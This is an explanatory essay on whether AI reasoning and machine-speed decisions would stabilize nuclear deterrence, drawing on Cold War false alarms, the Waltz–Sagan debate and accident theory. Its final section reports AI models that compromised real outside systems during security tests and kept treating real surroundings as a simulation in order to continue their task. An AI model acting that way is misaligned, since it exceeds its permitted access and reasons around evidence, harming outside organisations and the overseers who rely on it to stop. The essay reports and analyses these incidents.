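# Whether perfect rationality and machine-speed decisions would stabilize or destabilize deterrence

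## What is deterrence, and what would perfect rationality and machine speed change?

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the potential attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Between nuclear-armed states, it depends on each side knowing that the other could retaliate with devastating force even after being attacked. So far, humans have made the decisions that deterrence depends on, and it has come closest to failing because of misperception, false alarms and faulty command. Very capable AI systems might remove those failures, but they might also give nuclear rivals new reasons to strike first. Analysts have made plausible arguments for both outcomes.

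To deter an attack, a country must not only own nuclear weapons but also be able to strike back after being attacked. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made this point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a 1958 paper for the American research institute RAND. He observed that a single outdated bomb might destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground, so a country that merely matches its rival's arsenal may have nothing left to retaliate with. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy or disable the rival's forces before the rival can use them. A second-strike capability consists of forces that would survive a first strike and could still inflict unacceptable damage.

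### Two countries with 200 missiles each

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) worked through the arithmetic of a missile attack in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960. Suppose two countries, Red and Blue, each have 200 single-warhead missiles, and a missile fired at another on the ground has an even chance of destroying it. Suppose also that neither country would accept 100 warheads on its cities for any gain. If Red fires its whole arsenal at Blue's missiles, about 100 of them survive. Red then has no missiles left, and Blue can still do unacceptable damage, so Red has no reason to attack. Strategists call this kind of attack, on weapons and command systems rather than cities, counterforce.

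Larger forces make the attacker's task harder. Red would need more than 800 missiles to reduce an enemy force of 400 to fewer than 100, and more than 2,400 to do the same to a force of 800. Schelling concluded that a treaty cutting both arsenals to low numbers could make a surprise attack easier, contrary to the usual thinking about disarmament.

If each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, Red can fire half its missiles and aim five warheads at each of Blue's 200. It can expect only about six of Blue's missiles to survive (200 × ½⁵ = 6.25), with about sixty warheads between them, while Red still has 100 missiles and 1,000 warheads. If Blue fired first, the figures would be reversed. The gap between these two outcomes is the first-strike advantage, which is how much better it is to strike first than to be struck first if there is a war. Both countries may still prefer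 peace to either outcome. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton recounts in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) that the US government's 2010 review of nuclear policy favoured returning land-based missiles to a single warhead each to reduce the first-strike advantage.

In a crisis, the advantage of striking first becomes dangerous. Red does not want war, but it sees Blue's forces go on alert and reasons that if war is coming anyway, it should strike first. Blue sees Red's preparations and reasons the same way. Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first, even then. Acton distinguishes it from a narrower property, first-strike stability, which depends only on hardware: how well silos withstand a blast, how accurate the missiles are, and how many of them interceptors can stop. Crisis stability also depends on emotion, pressure, bad advice, miscalculation and poor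 communication. Perfect rationality would remove several of these human factors, but it would not change the hardware.

A country with vulnerable missiles can try to hide them. By the time Acton wrote, every nuclear-armed state had put missiles on road vehicles, submarines, or both. The country can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an attack but before it lands. Red's warheads would then hit empty silos, so Red would have less to gain by attacking. But launch on warning exposes both countries to false alarms, such as the one a Soviet satellite system produced in 1983. In the 1960s, Soviet planners relied entirely on striking before an expected American attack. They began developing launch-on-warning options in the early 1970s.

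### What perfect rationality includes

Perfect rationality has an exact meaning in decision theory. The computer scientists Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a perfectly rational agent as one that at every instant maximises its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. To find the expected utility of an act, the agent takes each possible state of the world, multiplies the value of the result by the probability of that state, and adds up the products:

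EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

Here a is the act, s is a state of the world, p(s) is the probability the agent assigns to that state given its evidence, and u(a, s) is the value it places on the outcome. Suppose Red thinks that if it attacks, it has a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 units of value and a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. The expected value of attacking is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so Red keeps the peace if it values peace at zero.

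No real machine fully meets this standard. Choosing an act takes computation, which takes time, so Russell and Subramanian conclude that perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments. They mention a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. At best, a real system can run the program that does as well as possible on its hardware, a property they call bounded optimality. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would presumably come closer to the ideal than people do but still fall short of it. The ideal is still useful as a limiting case, because if a danger persists between perfectly rational rivals, better reasoning alone will not remove it.

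Economists often use "perfect rationality" in a stronger sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a perfectly rational "economic man" who has complete information about the available options and perfect foresight of their consequences. The decision-theoretic definition requires neither, but it does require an agent to know everything that follows from what it already knows. The statistician Leonard Savage remarked that a person betting on some remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory. Even an agent that met this requirement could not locate a submarine if none of its evidence bore on the submarine's position. It could also be misled. Suppose that misleading test results persuade Red that each of its single-warhead missiles has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, when the true figure is 50. Red expects 20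 of Blue's 200 missiles to survive an all-out strike, but 100 do, even though Red may have made no error of reasoning.

Rational rivals cannot always learn what they need to know about each other by talking, either. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) points out that leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't, and have reasons to misrepresent both to get a better deal. Before the war of 1904, Japan's leaders knew that their army was better than Russia thought. But the Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and explaining how they planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

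Perfect rationality would not determine an agent's goals, because expected-utility theory requires only that its preferences be consistent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be. Deterring a rival by threatening to destroy cities therefore depends on the rival valuing them. A perfectly rational rival that did not care about cities would be right, given its goals, to ignore the threat.

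Perfect rationality also does not enable parties to make binding promises. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight in which both risk death, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can commit to leaving the other alone. Repeated dealings do not help here as they might in trade, because a gunslinger who trusts wrongly is killed. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but at least one would gain by breaking it. Fearon stresses that it can arise even when the parties understand each other's motives perfectly.

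### Better reasoning, better information, faster action

Discussions of AI and nuclear weapons tend to run together three changes that can happen separately.

Better reasoning means fewer mistakes in turning evidence into decisions. Optimists expect this to stabilize deterrence because frightened, tired or badly advised people misjudge what they see, and an actor without those weaknesses would not start a war by mistake. Pessimists reply that human reluctance has been a safeguard, and that a flawless reasoner would strike first whenever the calculation favoured it. This worry predates any serious AI. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could fall victim to their own correct reasoning about each other.

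Better information could steady both sides by exposing false alarms before anyone acts on them. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. But better information could also weaken stability, because similar methods might reveal the forces a rival relies on for its second strike. If Red and Blue again had one warhead per missile, and better targeting data raised the chance of destroying a missile from 50 to 90 per cent, each country would need 1,000 missiles instead of 200 to expect 100 to survive an all-out attack by an equal opponent.

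Analysts disagree about how far AI will expose hidden forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) notes that an attacker must track many mobile launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them all before they move. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, adds that AI could help a country hide its forces as much as it helps an opponent find them, for instance by steering underwater drones that imitate missile submarines.

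Machine speed usually means sensing, deciding and acting faster than a human could follow or interrupt. Horowitz suggests that this might help keep deterrence stable, because software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. It might also undermine deterrence, because a state that fears losing a war within minutes has a reason to adopt launch on warning or to give subordinates launch authority in advance. The benefit depends on a human using the extra time to decide, so it disappears if states automate the decision as well.

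### Who the rivals are

The nearest case is human leaders advised by AI. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026) reports that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into their command systems to process more information more quickly. Here AI mainly changes the information leaders receive. People still do the final reasoning, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people with no aid. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable indicators.

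A second possibility is that a state delegates decisions to AI, which then acts on instructions leaders fixed beforehand. The Soviet Perimeter system, built without modern AI, was a partial precedent. By most accounts, Horowitz writes, it would look for a response from the General Staff after detecting a nuclear attack and, if none came, transfer launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system, which the Modern War Institute essay interprets as a possible interest in full automation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, which gives such arrangements a strategic attraction.

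In 2024, however, the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons, as the journalist Joshua Keating (2026) recalls in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*. Horowitz expects states to be most tempted to delegate to AI when they doubt that their forces would survive a first strike. If so, the governments most worried about an attack would be relying on the least tested systems.

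Superintelligent systems acting for themselves would be a different kind of rival. Cold War planners feared that someone might set off a doomsday device by accident, but the device was, according to the Modern War Institute essay, a rudimentary object with no will of its own. A superintelligent rival could reason better, have better information and act faster, and its goals might not match any government's.

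Most existing evidence concerns human leaders, and much of it predates their use of AI for advice. Horowitz thinks even weak empirical claims about how AI will affect nuclear stability are hard to make, because states have only begun to bring AI into their nuclear forces. He also limits his analysis to AI built for specific tasks. There is no record of deterrence between superintelligent actors, so claims about them have to rest on theory and on experiments with today's language models in simulated crises. The theory may fit these actors better than it fits people, because much of it assumes players who make no mistakes.

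## How has deterrence between humans come close to failing?

Unlike the players in deterrence theory, the people who have run nuclear forces have made many mistakes, some of which brought deterrence close to failure. These mistakes fall into three groups. Misperception is misjudging what a rival intends or can do. A false alarm is a warning of an attack that is not happening. Faulty command is a failure within a country's own forces, such as a lost message, a rule that forces a dangerous move, or a subordinate who has lost contact and might act alone. Some crises involved more than one kind of mistake.

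### Misperception

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of misperception in *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He described a spiral in which two states arm because they fear each other. Each knows its own weapons are for defence and assumes the rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's countermeasures as proof of hostility. Threats that would restrain an aggressor make a frightened rival more dangerous, and leaders often can't tell which kind of rival they face.

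In November 1983, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union responded by putting fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany. An American intelligence review, quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), concluded that Soviet leaders really believed the United States was seeking decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first. The reviewers thought the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

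Jervis also observed that people see a rival as more unified and better coordinated than it is. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 on an air-sampling flight to the North Pole lost its way and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles took off to escort it home. President Kennedy had not ordered the intrusion, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to him the next day asking whether it was a provocation and pointing out that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

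Another finding was that people fit new evidence to what they already expect. Jervis did not consider this irrational in itself, because most evidence is ambiguous and nobody, including scientists, can interpret it without some prior belief. The mistake is to overdo it and to overlook that the evidence would fit a different belief equally well. A perfect reasoner would avoid that mistake. It would compare how likely a NATO exercise was if NATO planned to attack with how likely it was if NATO was only practising, and conclude that the exercise was weak evidence either way. But it would still not know what NATO intended, and if it had good grounds for suspicion at the start, it would remain suspicious.

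### False alarms

In 1980 the American warning system sent satellite and radar data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, which passed its analysis to other command posts. When something odd appeared, duty officers held a conference call. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 3,703 routine calls between January 1979 and June 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Four incidents led to calls at the next level, which brought in senior commanders. None reached the highest level, which would have included the president.

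One of the four was on 9 November 1979, when NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, because a test scenario had entered the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) is the official account given to President Carter. In it, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote that officers at other command posts noticed anomalies within sixty seconds, because the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. The conference called to assess the threat dismissed it in less than six minutes.

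By then ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Early press reports blamed a training tape that someone had loaded by mistake, although NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault.

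Seven months later a computer chip failed. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) sets out what followed on 3 June:

| Time after first false display | Event |
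|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, sees 2 incoming missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | Its bomber crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 minutes | Its screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's command centre sees 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that have supposedly already landed |
| 32 minutes | The conference of senior commanders ends |
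| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater found that officers disbelieved the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and officers at different command posts were seeing different attacks. The bomber crews started their engines because the duty officer was instructed to alert them on any indication of attack. NORAD could not see the error at first because its own screens received the data by another route.

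The senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to war, because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors. The GAO, Congress's watchdog, said in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Pavel Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, is also less reassured than the senators, and sees no good reason for the senior commanders' conference, since NORAD had already said that nothing was coming. When the fault recurred on 6 June, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the conference had ended. Podvig attributes this to the officers' checklists, none of which included the option of distrusting the display.

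A perfect reasoner at Strategic Air Command would not have known that the chip was broken, but it could have inferred a fault, as the officers did, because the sensors had detected no attack. Starting the bombers' engines might still have been the right choice, since it was reversible and a real attack would have left them only minutes to escape. Agahi suggests that AI could also recognise failing equipment from unusual patterns in sensor readings.

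The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused the alarm, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he mainly reasoned that the United States would open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

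Petrov's judgement was sound, but a mistake by him would probably not have been enough to start a war. The World repeats the popular story that he alone stopped a Soviet launch, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a command system with several further barriers. An alarm went up to the General Staff, whose duty officer would set up a call between the political and military leaders. If they agreed, they could issue a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to send a launch order but was not itself one. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before asking for the order. Soviet planners had considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it as their main option, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough, though the system would still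 have allowed it.

In the United States, the White House military aide William Odom wanted a similar ability to wait. In *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memo written after the June 1980 alarms, he argued for forces that could survive a very large attack and respond at a time of the president's choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". He compared the existing war plans to those of Germany and Russia in 1914, which nobody could reverse once they had begun.

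### Faulty command

On the day the U-2 strayed, American ships and aircraft near Cuba forced the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. It carried one nuclear torpedo and had no reliable contact with Moscow. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature inside had reached 45 to 60°C, and men were fainting. Vasili Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was aboard. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he recalled that the crews of the Soviet submarines off Cuba followed the crisis through snatches of American public radio and learned only after returning home that the world had been on the verge of war.

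Witnesses disagree about what happened next. Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intelligence team, placed the critical moment underwater in *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. He remembered American depth charges exploding beside the hull for about four hours before the captain, Valentin Savitsky, furious and exhausted, ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready. By his account, Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started above them, then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

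The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, places the incident on the surface at night, relying partly on Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above B-59's tower, shone searchlights at it and fired cannon past it. Savitsky thought the war had begun. He ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, so he could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the torpedo officer.

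Arkhipov does not mention the nuclear torpedo in his own account, but he does explain how the submarine could have ended up fighting. Its instructions allowed it to use conventional weapons if it came under armed attack. Arkhipov said that if Savitsky had dived at the first burst of fire, nobody would afterwards have asked whether the aircraft was shooting at the submarine or around it. Savitsky could not give the order because the searchlights had blinded him. That delay may have prevented a worse decision, because by the time he could see again it was clear that the aircraft was missing on purpose.

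A perfect reasoner in command of B-59 would not have panicked, and heat and bad air would not have affected its judgement. But like Savitsky, it would not have known whether war had broken out. It might have worked out that the carrier group, which had dropped charges for hours without sinking the submarine, was probably not trying to sink it. It could not have been certain, though, and its decision would have depended on its values. In Orlov's account, Savitsky wanted to fire to avoid disgracing the navy, even though he expected everyone aboard to die.

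On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket rising off Norway that looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine, according to Wright's *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995* (2015). The scientists had notified thirty countries in advance, including Russia, according to a history from EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin reportedly had ten minutes to decide what to do. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile* recounts that he received his nuclear briefcase, conferred with advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* notes that some experts, including Podvig, think accounts of the incident seriously exaggerate the danger. A perfectly rational leader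 in Yeltsin's place would have lacked only the advance notice, which the Russian government already had. Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz have debated whether large organisations can ever be free of such lapses.

### Do these cases refute deterrence theory?

In *Rational Deterrence Theory* (1989), the political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein argued that the theory describes decision-makers who do not exist. By their account, it assumes that leaders are rational, take risks for gain, face no domestic constraints, and know whether they are the challenger or the defender. In their case studies, leaders often challenged a stronger rival because they felt weak and saw no tolerable alternative, as Egypt's president Anwar Sadat did when he attacked Israel in 1973. Such leaders also tended to persuade themselves that the risks were smaller than they were.

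Lebow and Stein were responding to Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who had defended the theory in the lead article of the same issue of *World Politics*. Achen and Snidal argued that the theory predicts what states do and doesn't describe how their leaders think. The economist Milton Friedman had earlier illustrated this kind of reasoning with a good billiards player, who plays as if he had solved the equations of motion without having done so. Achen and Snidal also objected to how the theory's critics chose their cases. They argued that studying only crises makes deterrence look less reliable than it is, because when it works well there is usually no crisis to study.

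Their defence of the theory is more convincing for general patterns than for single emergencies. If leaders are usually deterred by strong retaliatory forces, the theory can be useful without describing how they think. But one misjudged warning could start a nuclear war, so it matters a great deal how an individual officer interprets a warning. Lebow and Stein's criticism would be much weaker if applied to rivals that reasoned perfectly, because they would think as the theory describes, although they could still start from false information.

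### Would a perfect reasoner have held back too?

Duty officers in these incidents sometimes broke the rules in order to wait. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, with a predicted impact off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, wrote that the Pentagon duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to Defense Secretary Brown, National Security Adviser Brzezinski and the country's top general. The officer considered it but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The object turned out to be part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

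A perfect reasoner could have reached the same decision from the same evidence. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose that a computer fault puts a false attack on the screen on 1 day in 120, or about three times a year, which is the upper end of what NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater. Suppose also that a real attack would always appear on the screen, and that in quiet times the chance of one on any given day is 1 in 100,000. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an attack on the screen is real is

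0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.0083) ≈ 0.0012

or about 1 in 800. In a severe crisis the daily chance of attack might be 1 in 100, and the same screen would then mean a 55 per cent chance that the attack was real. But if satellites and radars would miss a real attack only once in a thousand times, their silence brings the figure back down to about 1 in 800. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the rival's own reasoning about false alarms, which Schelling modelled separately.

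The calculation suggests that human doubt in 1979 and 1980 was mostly good reasoning, but that it depended heavily on political calm and independent sensors. If both had been missing, a perfect reasoner would have had to take the warning seriously, and a person who still dismissed it would have been right by luck. Petrov's inference from the five missiles was good but not conclusive, because Soviet planners feared a strike aimed at their leadership and command system. Agahi cautions that AI may lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a threat. A system that judged only the satellite signal would have missed Petrov's main argument.

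Sometimes restraint came from not knowing enough. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, received reports of unusual Soviet alerts and advised against raising American readiness in response. The declassified review praised the result but found that he had acted on instinct, without knowing how frightened Soviet leaders might be. Better-informed officers might have done the same to avoid mutual escalation, or they might have raised the alert because they concluded that a frightened rival was about to attack.

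People may also hold back because they can't bring themselves to kill millions, whatever the evidence. A perfect reasoner would share that reluctance only if its goals gave the same weight to avoiding those deaths. Not everyone involved in these alarms felt it. In 1979 or 1980 (sources disagree about which alarm it was), Odom woke Brzezinski to report a Soviet attack. According to his former aide Robert Gates, Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He waited for confirmation before calling the president, and a minute before he meant to call, Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches.

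We can't determine from the record how reliable human restraint is, because every crisis in it ended without nuclear war. If there had been ten serious incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through them all would have been about 60 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would have been 99 per cent, so survival is compatible with either level of risk. Even the number of incidents is uncertain, because Soviet submarine commanders tried to suppress the B-59 story for almost forty years, and before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false messages caused by computer faults.

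Because all these warnings were false, an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the evidence would have been right every time. Nobody knows how that officer, or a careful one, would have handled a real attack. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

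## Would superintelligent actors be free of organisational failure?

The officers who dealt with false alarms in the Cold War worked in large organisations, and much of what went wrong had nothing to do with any leader's wish to fight. Two American political scientists, Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, disagreed about how dangerous such failures are. They debated in their joint book, *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), whether the world would be safer if more countries had the bomb. The same disagreement applies to superintelligent rivals, which might also consist of many parts that no one fully understands.

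### Waltz: the danger is too plain to miss

Waltz's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A nuclear war could cost a state its existence, which is more than it could gain by attacking.
2. This is so obvious that leaders need no special skill or information to see it.
3. States want to survive.
4. So even a small chance of retaliation will deter an attack, whatever kind of government a state has.
5. States will also take good care of such dangerous weapons, so accidents will be rare and unlikely to spread.

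He concluded that major war between nuclear states is extremely improbable. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, he cited the example of China, which acted cautiously abroad even during the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution. The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a review of the debate, quotes his view that "not much is required to deter".

Simple arithmetic supports the fourth premise. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 units if its victim did not retaliate and lose 1,000 if it did. A 1 per cent chance of retaliation makes attacking a loss on average (0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1). An attacker that estimated the chance at 5 per cent when it was really 50 per cent would still be deterred. Waltz's argument therefore requires leaders to value survival, or something else that retaliation would destroy, but not to be perfectly rational. An AI system might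 not value any such thing.

### Sagan: leaders do not run the weapons

Sagan could accept the first four premises. As Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* explains, pessimists like him do not claim that leaders are irrational. They begin from the fact that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons. Sagan's argument is roughly this:

1. Leaders depend on large organisations to guard, move and operate nuclear weapons.
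2. These organisations follow routines, and their members have conflicting interests, such as budgets, careers and reputations.
3. Nuclear command systems are complex and tightly coupled, so small faults can combine in ways that no one foresaw and no one can stop in time.
4. People who fear blame hide near misses or explain them away, so the organisation learns little from them.
5. So serious accidents will eventually happen, even if every leader is rational and wants to avoid them.

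The crux is whether a leader's fear of war shapes what happens several levels below. Waltz assumed that it largely does.

Sagan took his third premise from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed it in *Normal Accidents* (1984) after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Complex interaction means that parts of a system affect each other in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot see or quickly understand. It often arises when one part does two jobs, or when two supposedly separate parts share a power supply or a data line. In NORAD's 1979 false alarm, for example, an exercise scenario reached the screens officers used for real warnings.

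Tight coupling means that steps follow each other quickly and in a fixed order, with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department rarely harms another and people have weeks to fix it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that in such systems small failures will sometimes combine into a disaster no matter how careful the staff are.

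Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. A few decades without a nuclear war therefore do not refute his theory, nor do they settle how reliable human restraint is. In his account, coupling matters as much as complexity. In 1979 officers had several minutes to compare the screens with other sensors, and a state under pressure to automate its response might give up those minutes.

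### How a safeguard can cause an accident

Engineers usually guard against failure by adding a backup. If two warning checks each fail once in 100 times, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each check's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about once in 900 times.

A backup also adds another part that can fail. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety measure broke loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. In June 1980, a faulty chip corrupted a message that NORAD sent as a safeguard, to check that its lines were open.

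Sagan's most striking example comes from Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a missile-warning radar station. In the 1960s the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber armed with nuclear weapons in the air nearby, so that if the station went silent, the crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. In January 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion. If they had, the station and the aircraft could have gone silent together, which is what American commanders would have expected to see in a Soviet attack.

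Safeguards can also change how people behave. Officers may check less carefully when they believe someone else is checking, and commanders may run a system harder because they think it has become safer.

### Can an organisation be reliable anyway?

High-reliability theory is the main alternative to Perrow's. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that operate dangerous technology with few accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed this record to constant training, duplicate equipment, leaders who put safety first, and authority for people on the spot to act. *High reliability organizations* (2019) adds learning from near misses and making better use of simulations and imagined failures.

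In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tested high-reliability theory and Perrow's normal accident theory on American nuclear forces. He found enough near misses, and enough reluctance to learn from them, to side with Perrow, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had seemed at first to favour high-reliability theory. He replied to the high-reliability theorists at Berkeley that organisations cannot train for events nobody has imagined. Organisations also face a dilemma over authority when their systems are both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires strict central control.

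The engineers Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) considered high-reliability theory too simple for complex systems and Perrow's theory too pessimistic about what good design can achieve. They distinguished reliability from safety, because a system can fail even when every part does what its designers specified. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander this way in 1999, when the software interpreted a signal caused by the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

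Their objection matters for superintelligence because it makes accidents partly a design problem, and a superintelligent designer might be much better at solving it.

### Which failures would better reasoning remove?

Some of the mechanisms Sagan described come from human limits and others from the structure of the system.

| Source of failure | Example | Would better reasoning remove it? |
|---|---|---|
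| Fatigue and stress | The captain of the submarine B-59 in 1962 | Yes, for any decision a machine makes |
| Limited attention | Officers following a checklist in June 1980 | Mostly, though computation still takes time |
| Career interest | Staff concealing near misses | Only if the system's parts have the same goals |
| Many interacting parts | Exercise data on live screens in 1979 | No, but it could find more of the faults beforehand |
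| Delegated authority | A submarine out of contact with Moscow | No |
| Hidden faults | The failed computer chip in 1980 | No, but it could allow for them |
| Untested conditions | Nuclear command during an actual nuclear war | No |

Better reasoning would reduce the structural failures but not eliminate them. A system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs that might interact and about 166 million groups of three. A superintelligence could check far more of these than human engineers can, and could prove mathematically that some software meets its specification. But the proof would not protect against a wrong specification or a failed chip. A perfect reasoner would assign some probability to faults it had not found, and would leave slack in the system to allow for them. Whether it could keep that slack would depend on what its rival was doing.

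### A single system

A single AI system with one set of goals would have no rival departments and no careers to protect. But its sensors, missiles and submarines would be spread around the world, and some would lose contact in a war. It would have to give their local controllers instructions in advance, much as Moscow did with the submarine B-59. Those controllers might reason perfectly and still act wrongly because news that the war was over had not reached them.

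Incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, offer some evidence of how single systems fail. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model still carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

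Anthropic called this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing its task. A machine can therefore show a bias like the one that career interests produce in people. A perfect reasoner would not have this bias and would have recognised much sooner that it was on the real internet. Whether it then stopped would have depended on its goals. Its reasoning would not have prevented the misconfiguration or corrected the false statement in its instructions before the test began.

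The company's checks before release gave no warning because it had never tried a security exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The company was also slow to find the incidents. An earlier search missed one from January 2026, which was found only in August. In a letter, Rep. Casar's office criticises the company for taking roughly three months to notice another.

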